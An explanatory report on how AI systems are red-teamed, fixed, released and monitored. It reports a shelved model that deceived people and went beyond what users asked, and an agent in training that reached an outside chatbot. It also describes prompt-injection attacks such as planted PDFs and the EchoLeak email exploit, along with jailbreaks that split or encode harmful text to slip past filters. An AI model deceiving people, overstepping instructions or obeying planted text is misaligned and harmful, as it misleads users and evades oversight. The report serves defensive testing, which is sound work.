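Test results can limit the estimated success rate only for attacks similar to those tested, because a real attacker doesn't pick attacks at random from the tester's list. Ten thousand failed attempts with old jailbreaks show that those jailbreaks rarely work on this system, but they put no limit on the success rate of a new attack, or of one that arrives in a scanned PDF when the testers only typed into the chat window. A report should therefore state the limit together with the attacks it covers, for example "none of 1,000 attempts using planted wiki pages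 succeeded".

An attack success rate measured on a sample of goals has a margin of error. If attacks achieve 20 of 100 goals, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 29%. A second system, on which attacks achieve 25% of a separate sample of 100 goals, may be no weaker than the first.

### One attempt against the best of 392

A margin of error doesn't make a comparison between two different quantities valid. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a published comparison of two ways to jailbreak Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their method, which varies the settings that control randomness, and 31% for a well-known method that searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt. They concluded that their method was more effective.

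The researchers collected one response per goal with the character-search method and 392 with the other method, which they ran at 49 settings with eight responses each. A scoring model then picked the most promising response for the judge to assess. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 attempts will succeed, so the number of attempts could explain much of the gap between the methods.

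Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical study that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for another. Both figures may be correct, but doctors can't use them to choose a treatment. A fairer test would give the character-search method 392 attempts as well. The software had produced a sequence of 500 strings, so the researchers could have tried 392 of them instead of only the last one. The method that varies settings might still do better, but the published numbers don't show whether it would.

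The researchers then tested how often an attacker could succeed through repetition alone. They sent the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak and collected 50 responses to each. They used a temperature of 2.0, which makes answers very random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success.

Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. The best had a success rate of 88% (±4 points), and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but the elaborate methods don't seem to have done much better than repeating a request 50 times. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a best-of-many success rate for a new jailbreak first show that the method beats simple repetition.

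The 83% figure comes from the same prompts that the researchers criticise as often harmless, so some of the successes may have been acceptable answers. Llama 2 is also several generations old, and users of a finished product usually can't change the temperature. Because current models may resist repeated attempts much better, the experiment is best read as a warning about how people calculate success rates.

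The company choosing a model for its assistant therefore can't compare one vendor's 2% attack success rate with another's 15% until it knows how many attempts each test allowed. If the 2% is for single attempts and the 15% is for at least one success in 50 attempts, the second model could easily be the safer one.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Even with the same goals and the same number of attempts, two systems can get different scores because the judge makes different mistakes on them. Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If a is the true success rate on single attempts, the rate that testers should expect to measure is:

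TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The first term covers the real successes that the judge catches, and the second covers failures that it miscounts.

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that are equally vulnerable, with a true success rate of 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each system. Yet it gives one a success rate of 0.46 and the other 0.60. Those figures imply the following results for 1,000 responses from each system, half of which are real successes:

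| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Real successes the judge counts | 380 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Failures the judge counts as successes | 80 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| Measured success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more real successes with System A and raises more false alarms with System B. It gets 200 of 1,000 verdicts wrong for each system, so a report that gave only its overall accuracy would hide this difference, and a buyer would probably choose System A for no good reason.

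A judge's false positives matter most when real successes are rare, as with a guardrail's alarms. Suppose the true success rate is 1%, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The measured rate will be about 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate, and most of the apparent successes will be false positives.

Repeated attempts make judge errors a bigger problem, because every attempt gives the judge another chance to be wrong. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts and these errors are independent, a system that resists every attack will still appear to fail on about 40% of goals after 50 attempts each. A high best-of-many rate may therefore reflect the judge's errors as much as the system's weaknesses. Missed successes also weaken a clean result. If the judge recognises only half of real successes, 1,000 attempts without a reported success rule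 out success rates above about 0.6%, compared with 0.3% if the judge misses none.

The choice of judge can change which model appears safer. In older tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a ChatGPT model judged the attacks, the order reversed, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Both judges also often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models.

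The type of attack can also affect the judge's accuracy. Strings of nonsense characters may confuse a model into giving an irrelevant answer, which some judges count as a success. Huang and colleagues found that their judge flagged responses containing only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text, so they filtered those out. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite evidence that models acting as judges may favour their own output.

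To measure the errors, testers can have people label a random sample of responses from each system, including responses that the judge did not flag. They can then estimate the true success rate by rearranging the formula:

a = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For System B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, and the result for System A is also 0.5. The correction depends on accurate labels. People also have to agree on what counts as a success, which Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies seldom define clearly. The formula applies to single attempts, so testers should correct the single-attempt rate before calculating a best-of-many rate.

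Testers can avoid most of this trouble when they can check whether an attack met its goal without using a model to judge, as when the goal is to get the company assistant to send a forbidden email.

### Severity

A success rate doesn't show how much harm a success would do. Suppose 40% of attempts get the assistant to write a rude limerick about a manager, and one attempt in 200 gets it to email the salary file to an outside address. The limerick is 80 times as common, but the company can apologise for it, whereas it can't get the salary file back. An attacker needs the file only once, and would have about a 63% chance of getting it in 200 independent attempts.

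The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to report how often they could reproduce each finding instead of reporting a single pass or fail. For agents, it ranks findings by how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect lasts into later sessions, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anyone can undo the damage. For document search, it considers whether information crosses a permission boundary and whether the problem affects one document or a shared source.

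Conventional security teams often rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a score from 0 to 10. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adapts this for agents. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts with a CVSS score for the underlying flaw and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

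uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor total comes from ten characteristics, each of which scores 0, 0.5 or 1:

- acting without human approval
- access to powerful tools
- control through natural language
- reliance on surrounding context
- varying behaviour
- reasoning that is hard to trace
- lasting memory
- changing identity or permissions
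- work with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown that it can be exploited and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 with weak or no protection, 0.83 with partial protection and 0.67 with strong, validated protection.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant so that it gives inaccurate results without triggering an alert. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1, but the assistant has a factor total of 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, so with no mitigation the final score is 7.1, which moves the finding from Low to High. OWASP takes a large uplift like this as a sign that the danger comes mainly from what the agent can do.

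The scale doesn't separate serious findings well from less serious ones. By CVSS score alone, three of OWASP's ten worked examples are Critical, three are High, three are Medium and one is Low. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High. The examples come from a list of major risks and assume no mitigation, so high scores aren't surprising, but a team that couldn't fix all ten at once would still need another way to decide where to start.

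Some important changes also make little difference to the score. Suppose the planted-document flaw in the company assistant has a CVSS score of 6.0 and the assistant has a factor total of 4.5. With a multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation, the result is 7.7. If the company requires human approval for every email, the factor total falls to 3.5 and the score to 7.4. Counting the approval step as a partial mitigation as well would lower the score to 6.1. Assessors could reasonably disagree about whether to do that, so one might report a High finding and another a Medium one.

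OWASP tells users not to average the scores, because the difference between 5 and 6 may not represent the same amount of risk as that between 9 and 10. An average can also hide a severe finding. For example, one finding at 9.5 and nine at 2.0 would average 2.75, which falls in the Low band. OWASP recommends comparing findings by band and treating scores within a band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equivalent.

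The AIVSS formula does not include a measured success rate. Variable behaviour raises the score, but an attack that works once in 1,000 attempts gets the same increase as one that works every time. A report therefore needs to include the severity score, the success rate and the number of attempts used to measure that rate.

For jailbreaks, the harm depends more on what the model helps an attacker to do. Anthropic has published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. It considers four things:

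- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of target or task it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0, regardless of other factors. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

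Assessors can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak produced one extremely dangerous result, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique was narrow or unreliable. This handles rare successes better than the AIVSS formula, although it relies on the assessors' judgement.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed its own CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks that takes into account capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Outside testers have reason to want an agreed scale. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, says in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity. FAR.AI tests models for many of those developers before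 release. With a common scale, the two sides would still have such disputes, but each would have to say whether it disagrees about the harm, the reach of the technique or the effort an attacker would need.

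## Fixing, retesting and deciding whether to release

A severity rating helps the company decide which findings to deal with first. Someone still has to confirm each finding, choose a fix, check that it works and decide whether the product is safe enough to release. Suppose testers report that a supplier's PDF can make the company assistant email part of an internal document to an outside address.

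### Reproducing the finding

A second tester should repeat the attack from the log, with the same model version, system prompt, documents and permissions, and count how often it works. In this example it works in 12 of 60 runs, or 20%. The testers will use that rate to work out how many runs they need to check the fix.

With a success rate of p before the fix, testers need about 3/p failed attempts in a row to rule out, at 95% confidence, that the fix did nothing:

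| Success rate before the fix | Chance that 20 attempts all fail if the fix does nothing | Failed attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 14 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 598 |

A single failed attempt with the planted PDF would be very weak evidence that a fix worked, because the attack would fail 80% of the time without one.

The 20% is an estimate, since 12 successes in 60 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 32%. Cautious testers would plan for the low end and make 24 attempts. Even if all 24 failed, that would show only that the fix had lowered the success rate, because the attack might still work up to about 12% of the time. If the document contains salaries, the company needs either hundreds of attempts or a fix that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

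### Choosing a fix

The company could respond to the finding in several ways:

| Fix | In the company assistant | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | The developer trains it to ignore instructions in documents | New wording may still work |
| Change the instructions | The system prompt tells the model to treat retrieved text as data | The model may not comply |
| Add a guardrail | A filter checks retrieved passages | The filter misses some attacks and flags some harmless documents |
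| Reduce permissions | The email tool accepts only colleagues' addresses | Planted text can still make the assistant mislead colleagues |
| Remove the feature | The assistant can't send email | Planted text can still corrupt its answers |

Changing the instructions takes minutes, so it is a reasonable stopgap. Retraining is usually up to the model's developer, and a company that rents its model may wait months for a version that helps. Reducing the email tool's permissions is probably the best choice for this finding, because the worst outcome is an email leaving the company, and ordinary code can prevent that.

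The choice of fix also affects the retest. A tester can check a permission without involving the model, and the tool should refuse a forbidden request every time. The first three fixes only change how often the attack works, so testers have to measure its success rate again. They also have to vary the attack, because a filter trained on the reported PDF will do very well against that PDF even if it would miss the same request in other words. Testers should know what the fix is and try to get around it.

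### Checking that the assistant still works

A fix can stop an attack by making the product worse at ordinary tasks, so the company should run the same set of ordinary tasks before and after the change and check which results differ.

Suppose the assistant completes 285 of 300 tasks before the fix and 270 afterwards. The net drop of 15 combines 20 tasks that used to work and now fail with five that used to fail and now work. Some changes in both directions are normal, because the model's answers vary. But if the fix had made no difference, a split as uneven as 20 to five would happen less than 1% of the time.

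Someone should then read the 20 failures. They may all be emails to outsiders, which the company knowingly gave up. If employees need to write to suppliers, approving a list of supplier addresses would bring back the vulnerability, because the attacker in the threat model is a supplier. It might be better to let the assistant draft these emails and have the employee send them.

### Accepting what remains

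After the permission change, nothing leaves the company by email, but the model may still follow the planted text in one run out of five and send a colleague a false message. Someone has to decide whether to release the assistant in that state.

The record should name that person. Otherwise, the testers can assume that the product team accepted the risk, while the product team assumes that the testers approved the release. The person also needs authority over whatever could be harmed. In this case that might be the head of finance, since the most likely false message is about payments. The record should include the finding, the rate before and after the fix, the attacks the testers tried, the reason for accepting the remaining risk, and the date or change that will trigger a review of the decision.

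For its most capable models, OpenAI formally separates assessing risk from accepting it. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk and recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Because those leaders are also responsible for the company's revenue, the committee's oversight is especially important.

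### Why a change calls for a new test

A decision to accept a risk applies only to the version of the product the testers attacked, so the attack success rates that supported it no longer apply once the company moves to a newer model. Changing the system prompt can also have unexpected effects. For example, a line added to make the assistant more helpful with forms might also make it more likely to follow instructions written in a form.

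A new tool can add more attack routes than it seems to. If the assistant reads from three sources that an attacker could write to and can take two kinds of action, planted text in a source could trigger an action in six ways. A calendar tool that reads and sends invitations adds one source and one action, which raises the number of routes to 12. Testing only the calendar would cover one of the six new routes, because the other five combine it with a source or action the company has already tested.

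Not every change needs the full testing programme. After correcting a typo in the system prompt, the company can rerun its automated tests, but if it introduces a new model or tool, people should also try again to break the system. Similarly, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says OpenAI must revise the safety reports it writes under EU rules if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. For its most capable models, OpenAI also considers at least every six months whether the report needs updating.

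### What a regression suite can and can't catch

A regression suite is a set of tests kept from earlier findings and rerun after every change. The company would add the planted-PDF attack to its suite, along with the document, the employee's question, the method of detecting success and the rates measured before and after the fix. If someone later widens the email tool's permissions to solve a different problem and the attack works again, rerunning the suite should reveal it the same day.

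A conventional test suite normally has to pass in full before developers can release a change. That rule doesn't work for tests that depend on a model. Suppose a suite contains 200 old attacks, and each still works 1% of the time, a rate the company has accepted. If testers run each attack once, at least one will succeed in about 87% of runs of the suite (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), so the rule would block most releases. Running each attack once can also miss a serious problem, because an attack that has returned to a 20% success rate will fail four times in five.

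The suite should have two kinds of test. Checks on permissions and on how the application displays answers should pass every time, and a single failure should stop the release. Testers run each attack on the model's behaviour many times and compare its success rate with the recorded rate.

A test can also pass for the wrong reason. If developers change the search software and the planted PDF no longer appears in the results, the attack will fail because the model never received it. The weakness is still there, and another planted document that does appear could exploit it. The test should confirm that the planted text reached the model, and report an error if it didn't.

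A test suite can't catch an attack nobody has tried yet, and its results become less representative as the product changes. OpenAI builds evaluations from incidents it has observed, but says a test is most useful when its tasks resemble real ones in type and length. An agent that misbehaves only after hours of work will pass a suite of five-minute tasks.

### OpenAI's reviews before each stage

In November 2026, OpenAI described how it moves a model from training to public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), sets out three stages, each with its own main protections:

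| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | In employees' everyday work | The model's alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | In products for the public | The model's alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation to prevent harm because it doesn't yet consider alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend, dependable enough on its own. A safety review of both the model and its safeguards precedes each new stage.

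OpenAI considers the move to internal deployment a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its infrastructure. Before this move, testers look for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replay records of real programming work to see how the model tends to behave. They also test how easy the model is to monitor. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to catch than one that doesn't. Employees then use the model with the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that the public will get.

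Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and tests the safeguards again with its automated attackers. It also reviews the alerts from internal use for signs that the model's behaviour has changed. Outside parties also test the most capable models.

A company with an HR assistant could copy the middle stage by releasing the assistant to one department first, with every guardrail on, and reading the alerts before anyone else gets access. This pilot is still a release that puts the department's data at risk, so it should come after the security tests.

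EconoTimes reports that OpenAI says demanding stronger evidence slows releases but gives the company more confidence to proceed. OpenAI doesn't claim that its isolated environments are impossible to breach.

### A model that failed its review

The reviews have stopped at least one release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

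OpenAI's decision to withhold a model is a change from the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024, none of which had led a developer to do so. It does not fully answer their complaint about security testing, because OpenAI's stated reasons concerned how the model behaved by itself rather than what an attacker could make it do. OpenAI did release the earlier GPT-6 Astra after concluding that it had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, but required stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI, a model at that level, given suitable tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI may therefore release a model with a dangerous ability if it trusts the safeguards, but a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions undermines some of those safeguards.

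Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. The same people could have decided the other way, and outsiders would have had little chance to object. An outside body would need enough expertise to make the decision and the legal power to enforce it.

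### What the government institutes found

The American and British institutes have the expertise but have worked with developers under voluntary agreements. UK AISI gives two purposes for this work: helping governments understand AI's risks and helping leading developers secure their systems. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described what the institutes had found:

| System | Finding | Response |
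|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | Two software flaws that became exploitable when combined with agent hijacking | OpenAI fixed them within one business day |
| OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | More than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports | OpenAI changed the product, the way it enforced its policies and the training of its classifiers |
| Anthropic's early classifiers | Hidden instructions containing false claims could get harmful text past them | Anthropic patched the weakness |
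| Anthropic's safeguards as a whole | A universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection missed them | Anthropic redesigned the safeguards |
| Anthropic's input and output filters | Attackers could disguise harmful text or split it into harmless-looking pieces | Anthropic improved the filters |

CAISI, the American institute, used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built. It then attacked the released version, so the two software flaws it found were in a product that people were already using. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws.

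The UK's institute began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tested them again. The teams met about once a week. Testing the whole product was particularly useful because some weaknesses came from its configuration. The institute found ways for harmful content to enter or leave the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the configuration to fix them. A marker phrase can reveal the same kind of configuration fault in the company assistant.

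Both developers gave the institutes far more access than an attacker would have. The testers had early versions of the safeguards, internal policy documents and models without their usual refusals. OpenAI turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts and let the UK's testers read its safety monitors' reasoning. Anthropic shared its classifiers' scores. Some of the attacks would have been much harder to find without this access, so the number of reports doesn't measure how easily a criminal could have got past the safeguards.

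Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company redesigned its safeguards after one finding to remove the underlying weakness, instead of blocking the particular jailbreak. A redesign takes more work and needs a much larger retest, but it makes sense when testers can easily produce variations on the original attack.

After the filters were fixed and went through more adversarial testing, Anthropic reported that its classifiers were still vulnerable to two broad kinds of attack. One split harmful information into segments that looked innocent, much like an attack the institutes had found earlier. These findings helped lead to the newer two-stage design.

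According to OpenAI, the UK's institute thought the company's full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. The published details come mostly from the developers, though NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also credits the work with concrete security improvements. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 a year later.

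### EchoLeak, a flaw found after release

Microsoft 365 Copilot, much like the company assistant, searches a user's emails and documents to answer questions. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal private data through Copilot by sending the user an email. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

The email contained instructions for the model. Copilot could retrieve the email along with the user's files, follow the instructions and put private data into a link to the attacker's server. The victim didn't have to click anything. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack combined several bypasses. It got past the classifier that Microsoft used to detect prompt injection, and then the software that removed suspicious links.

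Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* says the fix was finished in May 2025, about four months after the flaw was reported, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker had obtained sensitive user data. The flaw received a CVE number because the fault was in how the application handled text and links, which is consistent with NVIDIA's view of the CVE catalogue.

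Testing could probably have caught at least part of EchoLeak. Willison (2025) calls it an extended version of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen products. He uses "lethal trifecta" to describe a system that can read private data, take in text from attackers and send data out. A reviewer with a list of Copilot's inputs and outputs could have spotted all three abilities before anyone wrote an attack.

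Testing the display code directly with many forms of link would also have been a good way to find the gap in the link removal, if the testers had tried the right form. Knowing the general kind of flaw doesn't guarantee that they would have tried it, because Microsoft's software did remove links and presumably handled the forms its developers had thought of.

The classifier could have done well in a static test and still missed this email. Only adaptive testing, with the classifier, search and display connected, would have had much chance of finding the complete attack. The testers would also have needed to use the default settings, since those settings left users exposed.

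Microsoft may still have done such testing. It had an experienced AI red team, and even good testers can fail to think of a particular attack. But once Aim Labs had reported this one, it belonged permanently in the product's regression suite, along with variations on the links and wording.

### Monitoring after release

After testing ends, the product keeps taking in new documents and meeting new attackers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (February 2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that companies should treat successful attacks as a normal part of running LLM applications. They think better monitoring is more urgent than further improvements to the model, and that researchers have neglected it in favour of testing and guardrails.

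Zhang and colleagues base their approach on endpoint detection and response, in which a security team watches a company's computers for signs of a break-in and acts on them. Conventional faults often cause obvious symptoms, such as a crash, but an assistant that has followed planted instructions may still produce a fluent answer. They therefore want applications to record more of what led to the answer. They list 14 kinds of threat and match them with evidence to collect.

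To help catch planted documents, the application would log which passages the search returned, how highly it ranked them, where they came from and when they last changed. It would also store a hash of each passage so that an investigator could tell whether someone had altered it. If one supplier's PDF kept appearing in answers to unrelated questions, a person could review it. The application would also check that each tool's output had the expected form. A paragraph in a field that should contain only "yes" or "no" might be an injection.

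Monitoring, like guardrails, can raise false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for commands in retrieved text, but this could flag a harmless expenses procedure, which consists almost entirely of commands.

The more basic objection is that monitoring begins only once the system is exposed. In an attack like EchoLeak, the data could be gone as soon as the browser loads the link, and an alert would help only the investigation. Some attacks may not trigger an alert at all, as happened when IBM's testers broke into the servers behind a GitHub assistant.

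An alert's usefulness also depends on how quickly someone acts on it. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a configuration mistake. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI now stops the work automatically when a monitor detects that a research model has reached the internet. When staff order a halt, a central system now cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds.

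Monitoring can sometimes catch an attacker before an attack succeeds. The UK institute's testers set off many warnings while developing jailbreaks against OpenAI's safeguards, and an ordinary user would probably have been banned before succeeding. Such monitoring helps the developer more than its customers, because someone planning to attack the company assistant could practise on a similar product of their own. The company's logs might then show only the finished attack.

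Testing and monitoring therefore serve different purposes, since testing can remove a flaw before it harms anyone and monitoring can find what the testers missed. The company can also use a test to check the monitoring. When testers plant the PDF, they should note whether an alert appears, who receives it and how long that person takes to turn off the email tool. The company can then add attacks found by monitoring to the regression suite.

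### What the rules require

Some laws and standards now call for security testing, but they differ in whom they cover and whether anyone has to follow them:

| Rule | Who it covers | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | Law, with a disputed starting date |
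| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Documented adversarial testing, reduction of risks, incident reports and protection of the model | Law, in application since 2 August 2025 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers and operators of AI systems | Security testing before release and after major updates | Voluntary standard |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation | Evaluation of security, a decision on whether to proceed and a record of remaining risk | Voluntary guidance |

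Article 15 requires measures against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't name prompt injection, but its wording is broad enough to include it. The company assistant probably isn't a high-risk system while it only answers questions about leave, but it probably would be if the company used it to rank job applicants, because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses.

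Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. EU legislators took up the proposal in 2026, so the current text of the Act is a safer source for a company's deadline than an older guide.

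Article 55 covers only the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company that builds an HR assistant on such a model doesn't normally have these duties, but it can ask the developer for the results. The Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines its processes for the EU AI Act and California's law on frontier AI. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models used only inside the company, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. A law that applied only to public releases would not cover internal use, even though the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face involved models being tested.

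ETSI, a European standards body, based its standard EN 304 223 on a code of practice that the British government published in January 2025. Under the standard, developers should test before release, and operators, such as the company behind the assistant, should test before they put a system into use. A major update counts as a new version and needs a new security test. A customer can make the standard binding by writing it into a contract.

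NIST's 2023 AI framework recommends that organisations decide whether an AI system should go ahead, document the risks that remain and monitor the system in use. A 2024 companion document applies the framework to generative AI. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft that adapts its general cybersecurity framework to AI. None of these documents sets an acceptable attack success rate, and neither does the EU AI Act, so the company has to choose its own limit.

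Britain tests advanced AI models, but no law compels developers to take part. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, and in 2026 the country was still debating whether to make testing a legal duty. A law could stop developers from refusing access or offering it too late to affect a release, as they can now. It would be harder to compel the help that made the 2025 work productive, such as weekly meetings, access to unfinished safeguards and configurations built for the testers. Legislators could require access to the finished system for a minimum period before release and leave closer cooperation voluntary, but a developer facing penalties might become less willing to show the institute its unfinished work.
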